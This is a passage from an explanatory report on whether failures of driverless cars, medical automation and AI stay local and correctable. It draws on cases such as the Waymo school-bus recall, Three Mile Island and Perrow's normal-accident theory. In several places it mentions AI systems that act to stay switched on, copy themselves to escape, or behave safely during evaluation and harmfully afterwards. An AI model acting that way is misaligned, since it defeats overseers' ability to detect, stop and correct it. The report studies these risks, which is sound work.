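# Whether failures of autonomous systems and medical automation stay local and correctable

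## The claim and the premises it needs

An autonomous system is a machine that senses, decides and acts without a person approving each action, such as a driverless car. Medical automation covers software and devices that diagnose, dose, monitor, treat or assist surgery with limited human checking. Both make mistakes, and some of those mistakes kill people. Many writers hold that the harm stays local. In *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity*, the Edinburgh computer scientist Alan Bundy (2017) granted that a medical program may recommend the wrong treatment and that a self-driving car may crash, but concluded that such machines "pose a threat to individual humans, but not to humanity".

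Bundy argues in *Communications of the ACM* that the danger comes from machines that are too dumb and from people who think them clever. For example, someone watches a program beat the best human players at the board game Go and assumes that it must be intelligent in other ways too. Bundy cites four celebrated systems that were each superb at one task and useless at any other: the chess computer Deep Blue, which could not even move its own pieces; a driverless car that won a Pentagon competition in 2007; the quiz-playing program Watson; and the Go program AlphaGo. In his view, intelligence has many dimensions rather than a single scale on which machines will eventually surpass humans. He recommends that designers build systems that recognise when a case lies outside their competence and warn the user. He makes an exception for machines with the authority to launch weapons of mass destruction.

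A reader, Myriam Abramson, objected that four hand-picked systems do not represent the field and that smart machines can threaten humanity indirectly. Bundy replied in their printed exchange that people too easily extrapolate from a spectacular success in one narrow area to success everywhere, and that this error endangers individual people but not humanity as a whole. Others share his conclusion. ScienceAlert's *Here's Why AI Is Not an Existential Threat to Humanity* reports that the fact-checking site Metafact asked eleven experts, and nine of them (82 per cent) saw no existential threat. The nine included Bundy and the AI researcher Scott Fahlman, whose answer is reprinted in MacDonald's *Do AI experts think of AI as an existential threat to humanity?* Fahlman said that even terrorists armed with AI would do only localised damage. The poll was small, and it asked about the survival of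 humanity, whereas a driverless car could give a society reason to worry by threatening much less.

Narrowness alone is not enough to support the claim. If ten thousand hospitals run the same dose-calculating program, one mistake in it affects a great many patients, even though the program does nothing else. Systems have also become less narrow since 2017, and a single general-purpose language model can now write software and answer medical questions. The claim therefore needs a second premise, and most people who hold it already have one, referred to here as the offline argument: machine errors stay bounded because people can notice a faulty system, shut it down and fix it.

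### Local, correctable, catastrophic

Arguments about "threats" tend to conflate whether harm spreads, whether anyone can undo it, and how large it can grow, so it helps to use a separate word for each.

A failure is local when it harms only the people and equipment that the faulty unit directly serves, such as the patient attached to a pump or the people in and around a car. It is correctable when people can stop it and remove its cause before it does much more harm. It is catastrophic when it kills or disables people on a regional or larger scale, or does lasting damage to society.

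An existential catastrophe is the extreme case of a failure that spreads and cannot be corrected. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), a preprint on how AI failures might escalate, counts three outcomes as existential: human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. It excludes even a civilisation-wide disaster if people survive, can rebuild, and still have a say in what happens to them.

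Bundy contrasts threats to individuals with threats to humanity, but leaves out threats between the two. A failure that killed fifty thousand people in one province would threaten far more than individuals and far less than the species. An offline argument therefore needs to rule out catastrophic failures in general, not just extinction.

"Correctable" describes the failure, which can be fixed even when the injury it caused cannot. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car running Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted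 her path. The operator in the driver's seat, whose job was to catch such errors, was looking down towards her phone.

Uber stopped its road tests at every centre the next day. Its engineers then rewrote the software to allow for pedestrians who cross the road away from a crossing. When they simulated the crash with the September 2018 version, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and did not hit the woman. Road tests resumed that December, at lower speed and with two people in the car. Uber ran the simulation itself, but on the evidence the failure was local and correctable, although correcting it could not undo the woman's death.

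By contrast, an ordinary computer outage can spread harm widely, but almost all of the harm stops when the service returns, provided that nobody's life depended on it while it was down. *Are your SLOs realistic?* (2022), a guide by the Google engineer Ayelet Sachto to setting reliability targets for online services, includes a new release that breaks a sizable share of all requests among the incidents teams should expect. Users in many countries may meet errors within the same few minutes. Engineers then restore the old version or send the traffic to a region that still works. This may bring the service back before they have found the root cause, but Sachto remarks that users neither know nor care.

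### The seven premises

People usually state the offline argument as "if it misbehaves, switch it off." Sienicki and Sienicki accept that this is a practical and effective safeguard in many settings, and note that it assumes people can identify the dangerous activity in time, trace it to components within their reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. The conclusion that harm stays bounded also requires conditions on repair, numbers and opposition, and the full argument has seven premises.

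1. Someone notices the failure in time. A person or an alarm has to recognise the fault while most of the possible harm is still to come. The interval between the first harm and that recognition is the detection lag.

2. Someone is able and willing to stop the system. That person must know which system to stop, have access to it and the authority to act, and accept the cost of doing without it.

3. The stopped state is safe. Engineers use the term safe state for a condition in which a system can stay stopped without causing further harm; for driverless vehicles the standard term is minimal risk condition. A car at rest on the hard shoulder is closer to one than a car at rest in the fast lane.

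4. The harm ends with the stop. No other machine goes on acting on the faulty output, and nothing that the system has already set in motion keeps doing damage by itself.

5. People can repair both the fault and the damage. In Tempe the engineers could repair the software and nobody could repair the death, so a strict reading of this premise would fail at the first fatality. The offline argument needs a looser one, on which the wider damage (to a health service, say, or a transport network) is repairable even where the individual loss is not.

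6. Failures come few at a time. Hospitals, mechanics and regulators can deal with a trickle of faults. The premise excludes common-mode failure, in which many units fail simultaneously because they share a component, a supplier or a piece of software.

7. Nothing works against the stopping. No attacker hides the fault or restarts the machine, and the system itself does not act to stay on.

Some of these premises depend on others. An attacker who falsifies the readings on a monitor defeats both premise 7 and premise 1. Premise 2 depends partly on premise 3, since people hesitate to switch off something they cannot safely do without. Sienicki and Sienicki make a similar point about organisations, which may keep the legal authority and physical access to stop a system but still face strong practical pressure to leave it running because they have no workable alternative.

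If all seven premises hold, a machine can hurt people but is very unlikely to hurt a society. If a premise fails, harm to a society does not necessarily follow. For example, a faulty pump that nobody notices for a year breaks premise 1 but affects only the patients who use it. Refuting one premise therefore removes a reason for confidence but does not show that a catastrophe would result. Sienicki and Sienicki apply the same standard to catastrophic scenarios, requiring separate evidence for the first fault, its spread, the failure of the safeguards and the loss of any way to recover.

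### Counting the harm

The offline argument is at bottom a claim about quantities, and simple accounting shows which ones:

harm = (units in service × errors per unit per day × days until someone notices and stops them × harm per error) + harm from stopping + harm that continues afterwards

Suppose 500 clinics use the same dosing program, a fault in it causes one wrong dose per clinic every ten days, and 21 days pass before someone notices and stops it. Together the clinics give 50 wrong doses a day, or 1,050 in total, but each clinic gives only about two. Its staff could easily attribute those two errors to chance or a tired colleague, even though the pooled records of all 500 clinics would show errors every day.

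The other terms also need assumptions. If one wrong dose in a hundred causes lasting injury, about ten people are permanently worse off. If each clinic makes one extra mistake while staff get used to working out doses by hand again, stopping the program adds 500 wrong doses, which increases the total by nearly half. And if some hospitals have copied faulty doses into their own records, patients there keep receiving them after the program is turned off.

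By the definitions above, each of these five hundred failures is local, because the harm stays with the patients of the clinic concerned. Together they would be a scandal, but still very far from a catastrophic failure.

Premise 6 limits the number of units, provided that only units sharing the fault are counted. If the fault were confined to one clinic, the multiplier would be 1 and the total about two. The number of days depends on premises 1 and 2, and also on premise 7 if someone or something resists the stop. Once a fault is active, operators have more control over the number of days than over any other term. If someone had stopped the program on the third day, the clinics would have given 150 wrong doses. Premise 3 limits the harm from stopping. Premises 4 and 5 limit the harm that continues afterwards, and repairing the fault, as premise 5 requires, also prevents the same total harm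 from recurring the next year.

The remaining factors are errors per unit per day and harm per error, and no premise about stopping keeps either of them small. A low error rate comes from work done before the machine enters service. The robotics engineer Matthew O'Brien, quoted by ScienceAlert, relies on this when he expects any potentially dangerous system to be thoroughly tested and to have several redundant safety checks. The harm from one error depends on what the machine controls. Bundy's point about narrowness does help here, because a dosing program can poison its patient but can do little else.

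Engineers who run large online services already measure failures in this way. Conference slides published by USENIX (2018) define the expected cost of a risk as its likelihood multiplied by its impact, and calculate impact from the time to detect a fault, the time to repair it and the percentage of users affected. Sachto uses the same quantities and measures detection time from the user's perspective, so a log that arrives five minutes late adds five minutes to every detection that relies on it.

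She also recommends releasing changes gradually, over hours, days or weeks, so that someone can find a fault before it reaches everyone. In the invented example, a supplier who first tried the faulty version in 25 clinics would have caused about 50 wrong doses in the same three weeks. That assumes someone would notice the pattern in 25 clinics within three weeks, and with so few errors it might well take longer.

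The parallel fails in one respect, because an engineer who keeps a website running counts time offline as damage, while the offline argument treats it as the remedy. Any harm caused by going offline therefore has to be counted separately. The accounting also assumes that harms add up, so that the thousandth wrong dose is no worse than the first. If one failure makes the next more likely, or overwhelms the people who would have dealt with it, the total harm is greater than that sum.

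Opponents of the claim dispute different parts of it. Charles Perrow argues that people cannot step in quickly enough when a system is complex and tightly coupled, meaning that it has so little slack that trouble in one part spreads to others before anyone can act. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) accept something close to Bundy's view for narrow programs, whose failures they compare to ordinary security breaches. They reject it for a superintelligent system, one far more capable than any human, because a single failure might leave nobody able to try again.

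## The view that errors are limited by trial, error and repair

Defenders of the claim assume that engineers can try again after a failure. In their view, engineers make a machine safe by building it, watching it fail in small ways and repairing it, so that it makes fewer mistakes each year.

### Turbojets and the off switch

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, defended this view at a press event in Paris in June 2023, when he was chief AI scientist at Meta. Taylor (2023), in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity*, reports that LeCun compared human-level AI with the turbojet in 1930. Nobody could have explained then how to make a turbojet safe, LeCun argued, because nobody had invented one, but engineers eventually made it extremely reliable. On the possibility of AI taking over the world, he said that it is "still going to run on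 a data center somewhere with an off switch", and that people who realise a design is unsafe can decide not to build it.

LeCun developed the comparison in the TIME interview *Yann LeCun*. He said some critics imagine that a laboratory turns on a superintelligent system, gets one detail wrong and loses control at once. He compared this to sending the first transatlantic jet across the ocean with a thousand people aboard and no test flight, which nobody would do. He said anyone can think of hundreds of ways for a jet engine to blow up, but designing one that doesn't takes real expertise. A long list of AI disaster scenarios is therefore poor evidence that engineers cannot prevent them. He admitted that engineers have not begun to solve the problem for superintelligent AI, since nobody has a good design for one yet.

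The off switch and the turbojet support different parts of the case. An off switch supports premise 2, that someone can stop the system, but it does not help anyone notice the fault or ensure that the system is safe once stopped. The turbojet comparison is about error rates, which improved through trial and error that killed thousands of passengers, according to a note added by TIME's editors. Those deaths were spread over many crashes, and after each one the investigators, the manufacturers and almost all other passengers were still there to benefit from what was learned.

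### Wildavsky on small errors

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the general case for trial and error in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers before they do damage, with resilience, which means coping with dangers once they appear and learning from them. A regulator who relies on anticipation alone ends up demanding trial without error, so nobody may try anything new until they have shown it will do no harm. Wildavsky objected that people who must know in advance how everything will turn out cannot do anything at all.

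He also argued that the same thing usually brings both safety and danger. A vaccine protects most people and injures a few. Someone who forbids a risky trial also gives up whatever safety it would have uncovered, and nobody misses that benefit because nobody has seen it. For example, a health authority that bars a dosing program until its makers prove it faultless leaves patients exposed to tired nurses' arithmetic mistakes. Wildavsky preferred many small trials by many independent people, who would find mistakes before they did much harm.

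He recommended anticipation instead where people can predict a danger with confidence and know what to do about it. Where they cannot, he wrote, they are likely to prepare for the wrong danger, and general resources such as wealth, knowledge and spare capacity will serve them better. He also discussed an objection from the political theorist Robert Goodin, who held that trial and error is appropriate only if the errors will be small and people can recognise and correct them immediately. Goodin thought nuclear power met neither condition, because a reactor accident can be enormous and a radiation leak may cause illness that appears only years later.

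Wildavsky's argument therefore depends on somebody keeping the trials small, for example through the gradual releases that Sachto recommends.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply similar reasoning to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a Knight First Amendment Institute essay. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet. They argue that AI may transform society, but over decades, and that people can remain in control of it. They present this as their view of the median outcome and say they cannot be certain of it.

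Narayanan and Kapoor argue in part that organisations adopt AI slowly where mistakes could do serious harm. They had earlier listed about 50 uses of statistical prediction to make decisions about individuals, such as estimating who will reoffend, and most still relied on decades-old techniques with a few hand-picked variables. They attribute the delay largely to safety, because developers struggle to predict how a complex model will behave in use. One of their examples is a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that did well in internal tests but then missed two thirds of cases.

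The same constraint slowed the development of self-driving cars. DeepMind's AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself, since losing a game does no harm. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated rounds of driving and data collection, but this took more than two decades because developers could not safely expand each round of testing far beyond the last. If adoption stays this slow, faults will appear while few units are in service, which supports premise 6.

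Narayanan and Kapoor also think that engineers already have most of the tools they need. Fail-safes put a malfunctioning system into a safe state, and circuit breakers stop operations automatically when a measurement crosses a set limit. Stock exchanges have used circuit breakers more widely since the flash crash of 2010. The principle of least privilege, from computer security, gives each program only the access its task requires. Designers can also make actions reversible. None of these measures requires a person to approve every decision. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that systems requiring such approval would either end up with people approving decisions without checking them or lose to cheaper, less safe competitors.

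They apply the same reasoning to an AI system that takes its instructions too literally. If someone told a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. A machine with that defect would fail in a minor job long before anyone trusted it with an important one.

They recommend resilience for the shocks that get through, and define it much as Wildavsky did. Their proposals include early warning systems, compulsory reporting of adverse events, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They also favour competition and openly released models, so that society does not depend on a few suppliers, though they concede that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control.

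Narayanan and Kapoor continued this work in February 2026 with a paper, written with Stephan Rabanser, on the reliability of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using software tools and networks. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), they propose that developers measure reliability separately from accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind. The distinction matters for repair because engineers can more easily trace a fault that recurs under the same conditions than one that comes and goes. Narayanan and Kapoor's index of their own essays, *At a glance*, also lists one from May 2026 on whether AI risks require extraordinary government intervention. Its subtitle, "Let's not skip the hard work of AI governance", suggests that they still prefer ordinary regulation. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides on the same project, Narayanan answered the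 question of how prepared society is for catastrophic risks with "We have work to do but we're on track."

The 2025 essay names cases that might not fit this view. A firm whose AI agent controlled almost every consumer device could cause catastrophic data loss before its poor safety record put it out of business. An agent might also escape from an obscure company and copy itself, though the authors consider such catastrophes speculative. The essay does not cover military AI.

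They use "local" more loosely than this report does. They write that countries will feel the effects of their own accidents locally, meaning within their borders, and compare AI accidents to nuclear power accidents. But fallout from Chernobyl reached much of Europe, so even in their own example the harm did not always stay within the country that had taken the risk.

### Aircraft and driverless cars

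Airlines provide the best long-run evidence for the view. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra found in *Airline safety: Still getting better?* (2024) that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings on commercial flights worldwide between 1968 and 1977. Between 2018 and 2022, one died for every 13.7 million, a risk roughly 39 times lower. Aircraft became far more automated over the same half-century, so the record at least shows that heavy automation and falling death rates can go together. It cannot show how much of the improvement came from learning after crashes and how much from work done before any aircraft flew.

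Driverless cars have a much shorter record, but researchers can compare it directly with human driving. Kusano and colleagues, who work for Waymo, the largest operator in the United States, published a peer-reviewed comparison in 2025 that covers 56.7 million miles driven with nobody at the wheel. They found 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that, of the eleven crash types Kusano and colleagues compared, collisions between vehicles at intersections showed the largest reduction. That reduction was 96 per cent for crashes with any reported injury. In an earlier comparison over 7.1 million miles, the same group found overall reductions of 80 per cent for crashes with any reported injury and 55 per cent for crashes reported to the police.

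Insurance claims provide similar evidence. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for bodily injury than among drivers in general. Even compared with recent cars that have modern driver-assistance features, the reductions were 86 and 90 per cent.

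Waymo staff took part in all three studies, so an outside check is valuable. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* provides a partial one, using crash reports from every company that files them with the federal regulator to compare the mix of crash types with the mix in human drivers' crashes. Its results agree with those of Kusano and colleagues, but it lacks mileage data, so it cannot be used to estimate how often driverless cars crash.

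None of these studies covers enough miles to show whether the cars kill fewer people. American drivers cause on average a little over one death per 100 million miles, so they would have caused fewer than one death over the distance in the 2025 study. Waymo passed 200 million miles in February 2026, but at the same rate human drivers would have caused only two or three deaths over that distance.

An average over past miles is also weak evidence of how the next software update will perform. A fault in an update will be in every car that receives it, however well the previous version drove.

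### The school-bus recall

That happened to Waymo in the autumn of 2025. Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has its stop arm out, and stay stopped until it has finished loading. Waymo's cars also followed a courtesy rule against holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software version dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. With that version, a car stopping for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and drove on while the lights were still flashing.

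Waymo described the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator. The new software version reached most of the fleet in mid-September. On 22 September Waymo's routine monitoring picked up a car that slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus and then passed it, but the company only later recognised this as the first known case. In October its engineers investigated why such events had become more frequent and found the cause. NHTSA opened its own inquiry on 17 October, after reports that the cars were breaking the law around school buses.

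On 30 October a Waymo safety committee decided to send out a correction before the next scheduled release. The company tested it and installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. When Waymo filed the formal recall on 10 December, all 3,067 affected vehicles already had the new software. Waymo owns the cars, so it had no customers to notify and no garage visits to arrange. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

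So far, the episode fits the theory well. The last update came only 56 days after the first known case, and nobody was hurt. But Waymo never took the cars off the road.

The Austin school district, whose buses carry cameras, had counted 19 incidents of Waymo robotaxis passing stopped school buses since the start of the school year. It asked Waymo to suspend its service while children were being picked up and dropped off. In a letter of 20 November, the district reported that five incidents had occurred that month after Waymo's updates, according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026). Some of those cars may still have been waiting for the correction, since the installation ran until the 17th. NHTSA asked Waymo whether it would comply with the district's request. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for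 improperly passing school buses* quotes a district spokesperson as saying that Waymo had "refused to cease operations" during those hours.

Violations were still occurring more than a month after the last update. On 19 December, a Waymo car slowed but apparently did not stop as an adult and a child crossed in front of it to reach a school bus. By then the district's cameras had recorded at least 22 violations, with children visible in seven, according to The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows*.

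Investigators know more about an incident on 12 January 2026, described in the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car stopped correctly for the bus and sent Waymo's remote assistance staff a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An employee in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

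The November correction could not have prevented what happened in January. It removed one cause, a courtesy rule that overrode the duty to wait. In January the software did wait, but a person gave it the wrong answer. Engineers may therefore repair one fault while the dangerous behaviour continues for another reason. Premise 5 requires them to fix every cause that keeps producing the harm, and they may not find all of them on the first attempt.

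In November 2026 NHTSA opened a further inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. It noted that most of the incidents had occurred after Waymo said the correction was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). If Waymo's account is right, the correction took about six months instead of two.

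Waymo also maintains that its cars behave better around school buses than people do, and its safety chief pointed out that human drivers had been committing more than 10,000 school bus violations a year in the district. Human drivers cover far more miles there, so the two totals do not show who is more careful. Still, the failure stayed local throughout, and none of the reported bus incidents injured a child. The episode supports the view that repair eventually works, but it offers little support for the idea that people will switch off a faulty system while they repair it.

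### Bundy's exception

Waymo could take several attempts to correct an error because one wrong decision endangered at most a few people. The same would not be true of machines with the authority to launch weapons of mass destruction, which Bundy excludes from his claim.

His example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile shield that President Ronald Reagan and the physicist Edward Teller promoted in 1983. Satellites would detect the launch of Soviet missiles, and x-ray lasers would destroy them from space. The system would have had only seconds to act, too little time for a person to check the alarm. Bundy and many other computer scientists argued that the most likely result was a false alarm that would start the war the system was meant to prevent. Early-warning systems had already mistaken a rising moon and a flock of geese for an attack, but on those occasions a person could call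 off the response.

A group from Edinburgh that included Bundy put the argument to scientists at the British Ministry of Defence, who admitted that they agreed. The programme later became what Bundy calls a saner one. He is describing events he took part in, and the end of the Cold War and technical problems with the lasers surely contributed to the change too.

The proposed shield was as narrow as a chess computer, but its narrowness would not have limited the damage. It was dangerous because its first serious mistake could have been irreversible and nobody would have had time to intervene. The exception therefore applies to any machine with both properties, whether or not it controls weapons.

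The danger also disappeared without trial and error. The critics predicted the failure with some confidence and knew that the remedy was to keep a person in the chain of command. By Wildavsky's conditions, anticipation was the right strategy here, so Bundy's best example is a case where foresight worked.

### Whether the safe technologies are typical

Sceptics can object that the turbojet is a convenient example, since people remember it as a success because it became safe. Leaded petrol would suggest a gloomier conclusion. Oil companies began selling it in the 1920s, and the last country to sell it for cars stopped only in 2021. Histories of technology also cannot include one that destroyed civilisation, because nobody would be left to record it.

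Defenders of this view can also fairly cite technologies that were unsafe at first. Narayanan and Kapoor list steamboats, mines, meatpacking plants and garment factories, which all had dreadful records until regulation made owners pay for poor safety. They see the same pressure on driverless cars, where the cautious Waymo overtook Cruise, which lost its licence, and Uber, which had to sell its self-driving unit. Abandoning a technology also counts as a correction, as when airlines gave up passenger airships instead of perfecting them.

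But Narayanan and Kapoor also give social media as a counterexample. They accept that market forces probably did not align social media companies' interests with society's, and that regulators were slow to act. People can usually establish what failed in a car crash and who made the failed part, but researchers still disagree about whether recommendation algorithms have harmed teenagers or elections. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media.

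The record of safe technologies is thus good evidence about machines whose failures people can see and trace, including cars and, in many cases, medical devices, but weak evidence about machines whose harm is diffuse or slow to appear.

### Errors that leave no second attempt

The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a more basic difficulty in *Existential Risks* (2002). Humanity learned to manage dangerous animals, epidemics and industrial accidents by suffering them many times and adjusting, but after an existential catastrophe nobody would be in a position to learn from it. Bostrom concluded that people must deal with such risks through foresight rather than by waiting to see what happens.

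This is logically hard to dispute, but it applies only to the extreme case. If a failure killed fifty thousand people in one province, the survivors could still investigate and rebuild, but that would be an appalling way to learn. Anyone who relies on trial and error therefore needs some assurance beforehand about how bad the worst error could be. Such an assurance is easy to give for a dosing program or a single taxi, but nobody could give one for the missile shield.

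LeCun, Narayanan and Kapoor reply that Bostrom's situation need never arise, because developers start small. A new jet first flies with a test crew, and an AI system has to perform well on minor tasks before anyone gives it major ones. This reply is strong when a machine fails in a small test the same way it would in full service. The software in Waymo's cars, for example, could not recognise a test and had no reason to behave better during one.

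Trial, error and repair may not limit the errors of more capable systems. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading AI models have already shown some deceptive behaviour, and that a system might appear safe during evaluation and then cause harm once it had gained more power. They regard this as an important engineering problem. They argue that developers can examine a model's internal workings, and that advances in AI improve the detection of deception as well as the deception itself.

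## The view that complex, tightly coupled systems fail faster than people can respond

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems do not give operators enough time to work out what needs repairing or to repair it. The operators may notice at once that something is wrong and still not know what to stop. If Perrow is right, premises 1 and 2 of the offline argument fail in these systems even when the staff are competent and alert.

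### Component failures and system accidents

Perrow distinguishes two kinds of accident. In a component failure accident, which is far more common, a part breaks and people who know the system can trace how the damage follows, as when a dam gives way. In a system accident, two or more failures, often small ones, combine in a way that no designer or training course anticipated. Operators could easily have handled each failure on its own. In *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article on the theory, Perrow calls system accidents "normal" because they are an inescapable part of the system, although they may be very rare.

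Interactive complexity allows faults to combine in ways no one foresaw. The parts of complex systems tend to sit close together, share components or feed back into one another, and operators have to infer what is happening inside from indirect readings. For example, a chemical plant may use waste heat from one stage to warm an earlier one, so a fault can travel backwards as well as forwards. Perrow calls a system without such connections linear. An assembly line is linear because a fault in the middle will not combine unexpectedly with a fault near the end.

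How tightly a system is coupled determines whether people can contain a failure. In a tightly coupled process, operators cannot delay or reorder the steps, and they have only the spare capacity that the designers planned for. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so it can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision before it has much effect.

Since a system can have either property without the other, Perrow placed systems on a two-by-two chart. These are some of his examples:

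| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, most manufacturing, post offices | Universities, research and development firms |

Perrow expects system accidents in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. He says many systems started that way, and almost all of them became more linear or more loosely coupled over time. One of his examples is the jet engine, which is more linear than the piston engine. LeCun uses the jet engine as his model of a technology that became safe through trial and error, but on Perrow's account it had also become simpler.

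Engineers usually respond to an accident by adding safeguards, but Perrow thinks this can backfire. A new alarm or backup is another part that can fail, and it can interact with the rest of the system. At Chernobyl, tests of a new safety system helped produce the meltdown.

Perrow also doubts that an organisation can meet the conflicting demands of tight coupling and complexity. Tight coupling requires central control, because events move quickly and only the people at the top can see the whole system. But complexity requires leaving decisions to the people beside the equipment, because only they can make sense of an odd combination of small faults.

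### Three Mile Island

Perrow developed the theory from an accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. At about 4 a.m., the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. Ohio University's *Book Review*, which retells his account, attributes this to a false control signal, probably caused by a leak of about a cup of water. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically.

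Emergency pumps started but pumped against closed valves. Maintenance workers had shut the valves two days earlier, and a repair tag hid one of the two lights that could have alerted the operators. The operators discovered the problem eight minutes later.

Meanwhile, pressure rose in the reactor's own cooling circuit, and a relief valve opened as it should have but then stuck open. A light in the control room indicated that the valve was closed, but the light registered only that the signal to close had been sent. All four failures (the stopped pumps, the closed valves, the stuck valve and the misleading light) had combined within 13 seconds.

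Cooling water escaped through the open valve for 140 minutes. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, the plant had no instrument that measured the water level around the reactor core. The operators judged it from the level in a connected tank, the pressuriser, which remained high. They had been trained never to let that tank fill completely, so they cut back the emergency cooling water. The core overheated and more than half of it melted. Perrow credits someone who arrived about two hours into the accident with the insight that saved the rest of the core.

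A shutdown could not have prevented this, because the reactor had already shut down in the first moments. Radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel after the chain reaction stops, so the operators still had to cool it.

Yet the accident hurt almost nobody. The NRC estimates that the roughly two million people nearby received an average dose of about 1 millirem, compared with 6 from a chest X-ray, and reports no detectable health effects. Researchers at Columbia University and the University of Pittsburgh also concluded that the release had negligible effects on health. Marsh (2023), in *Nuclear Reactor Partial Meltdown*, records no deaths or injuries and a cost of $973 million. Regulators afterwards changed operator training, control-room instruments and emergency drills. The NRC says these changes made reactors safer, though it is judging its own reforms.

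A defender of the offline argument can therefore cite Three Mile Island as a failure that stayed local and that the industry learned a great deal from. Perrow was more struck by how close it came to being worse. Hydrogen from the damaged core exploded 33 hours into the accident, raising the pressure to half of what the containment building was designed to withstand.

### Where hospitals and AI systems belong

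Perrow's chart omits hospitals, but his later article names both hospitals and medical equipment among the complex, tightly coupled systems. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary of the book for people who work on patient safety, says that many health care organisations are complex but that only hospitals would count as tightly coupled. Some hospital processes, once begun, must finish within a certain time. For example, a surgeon cannot leave a patient open on the table while colleagues work out why two monitors show different readings.

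But much of that coupling runs through one patient's body. A system accident in an operating theatre could kill the patient without affecting anyone in the next room, which makes it a local failure. It could spread only through something patients share, such as a pharmacy or records system.

Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) added AI to the chart in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*. They consider current AI complex but loosely coupled, and expect future AI to be complex and tightly coupled, like nuclear plants. Machine translation illustrates the complexity. Older programs worked in separate stages, and engineers could check the output of each stage before passing it on. Now a single neural network does the whole job, and engineers can't check it stage by stage.

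They rated current AI as loosely coupled because few systems connected one model to another. They expected this to change, for example in driverless cars that take passengers' orders through a language model. If the model misunderstood a passenger, the error could then affect the brakes. They suggest a confirmation screen, which loosens the coupling by giving the passenger time to say no. They propose two further dimensions: availability, because anyone can obtain AI models while few people can obtain a reactor, and incompleteness, because models work only up to a certain level of accuracy.

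AI agents now routinely pass work to other programs, so the prediction about coupling has held up well. Bianchi and colleagues said they assumed no fatal risks from AI any time soon, but they present Chernobyl as unfolding much as Perrow had outlined. Perrow disagrees. He writes that Chernobyl, the Bhopal chemical disaster and the loss of the space shuttle Challenger were not truly system accidents, because people had made large and avoidable mistakes. The most famous disasters are therefore weaker evidence for his theory than they first appear.

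*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses Perrow's theory to separate risks that follow a direct path to harm from those that arise through feedback and unforeseen interaction. It puts the deliberate use of AI to make biological weapons in the first group, where the theory has little to add. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) uses the theory to question a safeguard, software that explains an AI system's errors to its operators. A wrong explanation may delay the diagnosis, much as conflicting pressure gauges confused the staff at Three Mile Island.

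### Two trading failures

Perrow later suggested that global financial markets might be among the risky systems. Two failures in those markets developed within minutes.

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, in an already nervous market, a fund manager began selling about $4 billion of E-Mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. According to the regulators' account in WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the selling program aimed to sell 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, who use programs to buy and sell very rapidly, bought the first contracts and then began to resell them. Their selling raised the trading volume, so the fund manager's program sold faster. Few long-term investors were buying, and the high-frequency traders were soon passing contracts back and forth among themselves.

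The fall spread from futures to shares. At its lowest, the Dow Jones index was nearly 1,000 points (about 9 per cent) below the previous day's close, and most of that drop happened within minutes.

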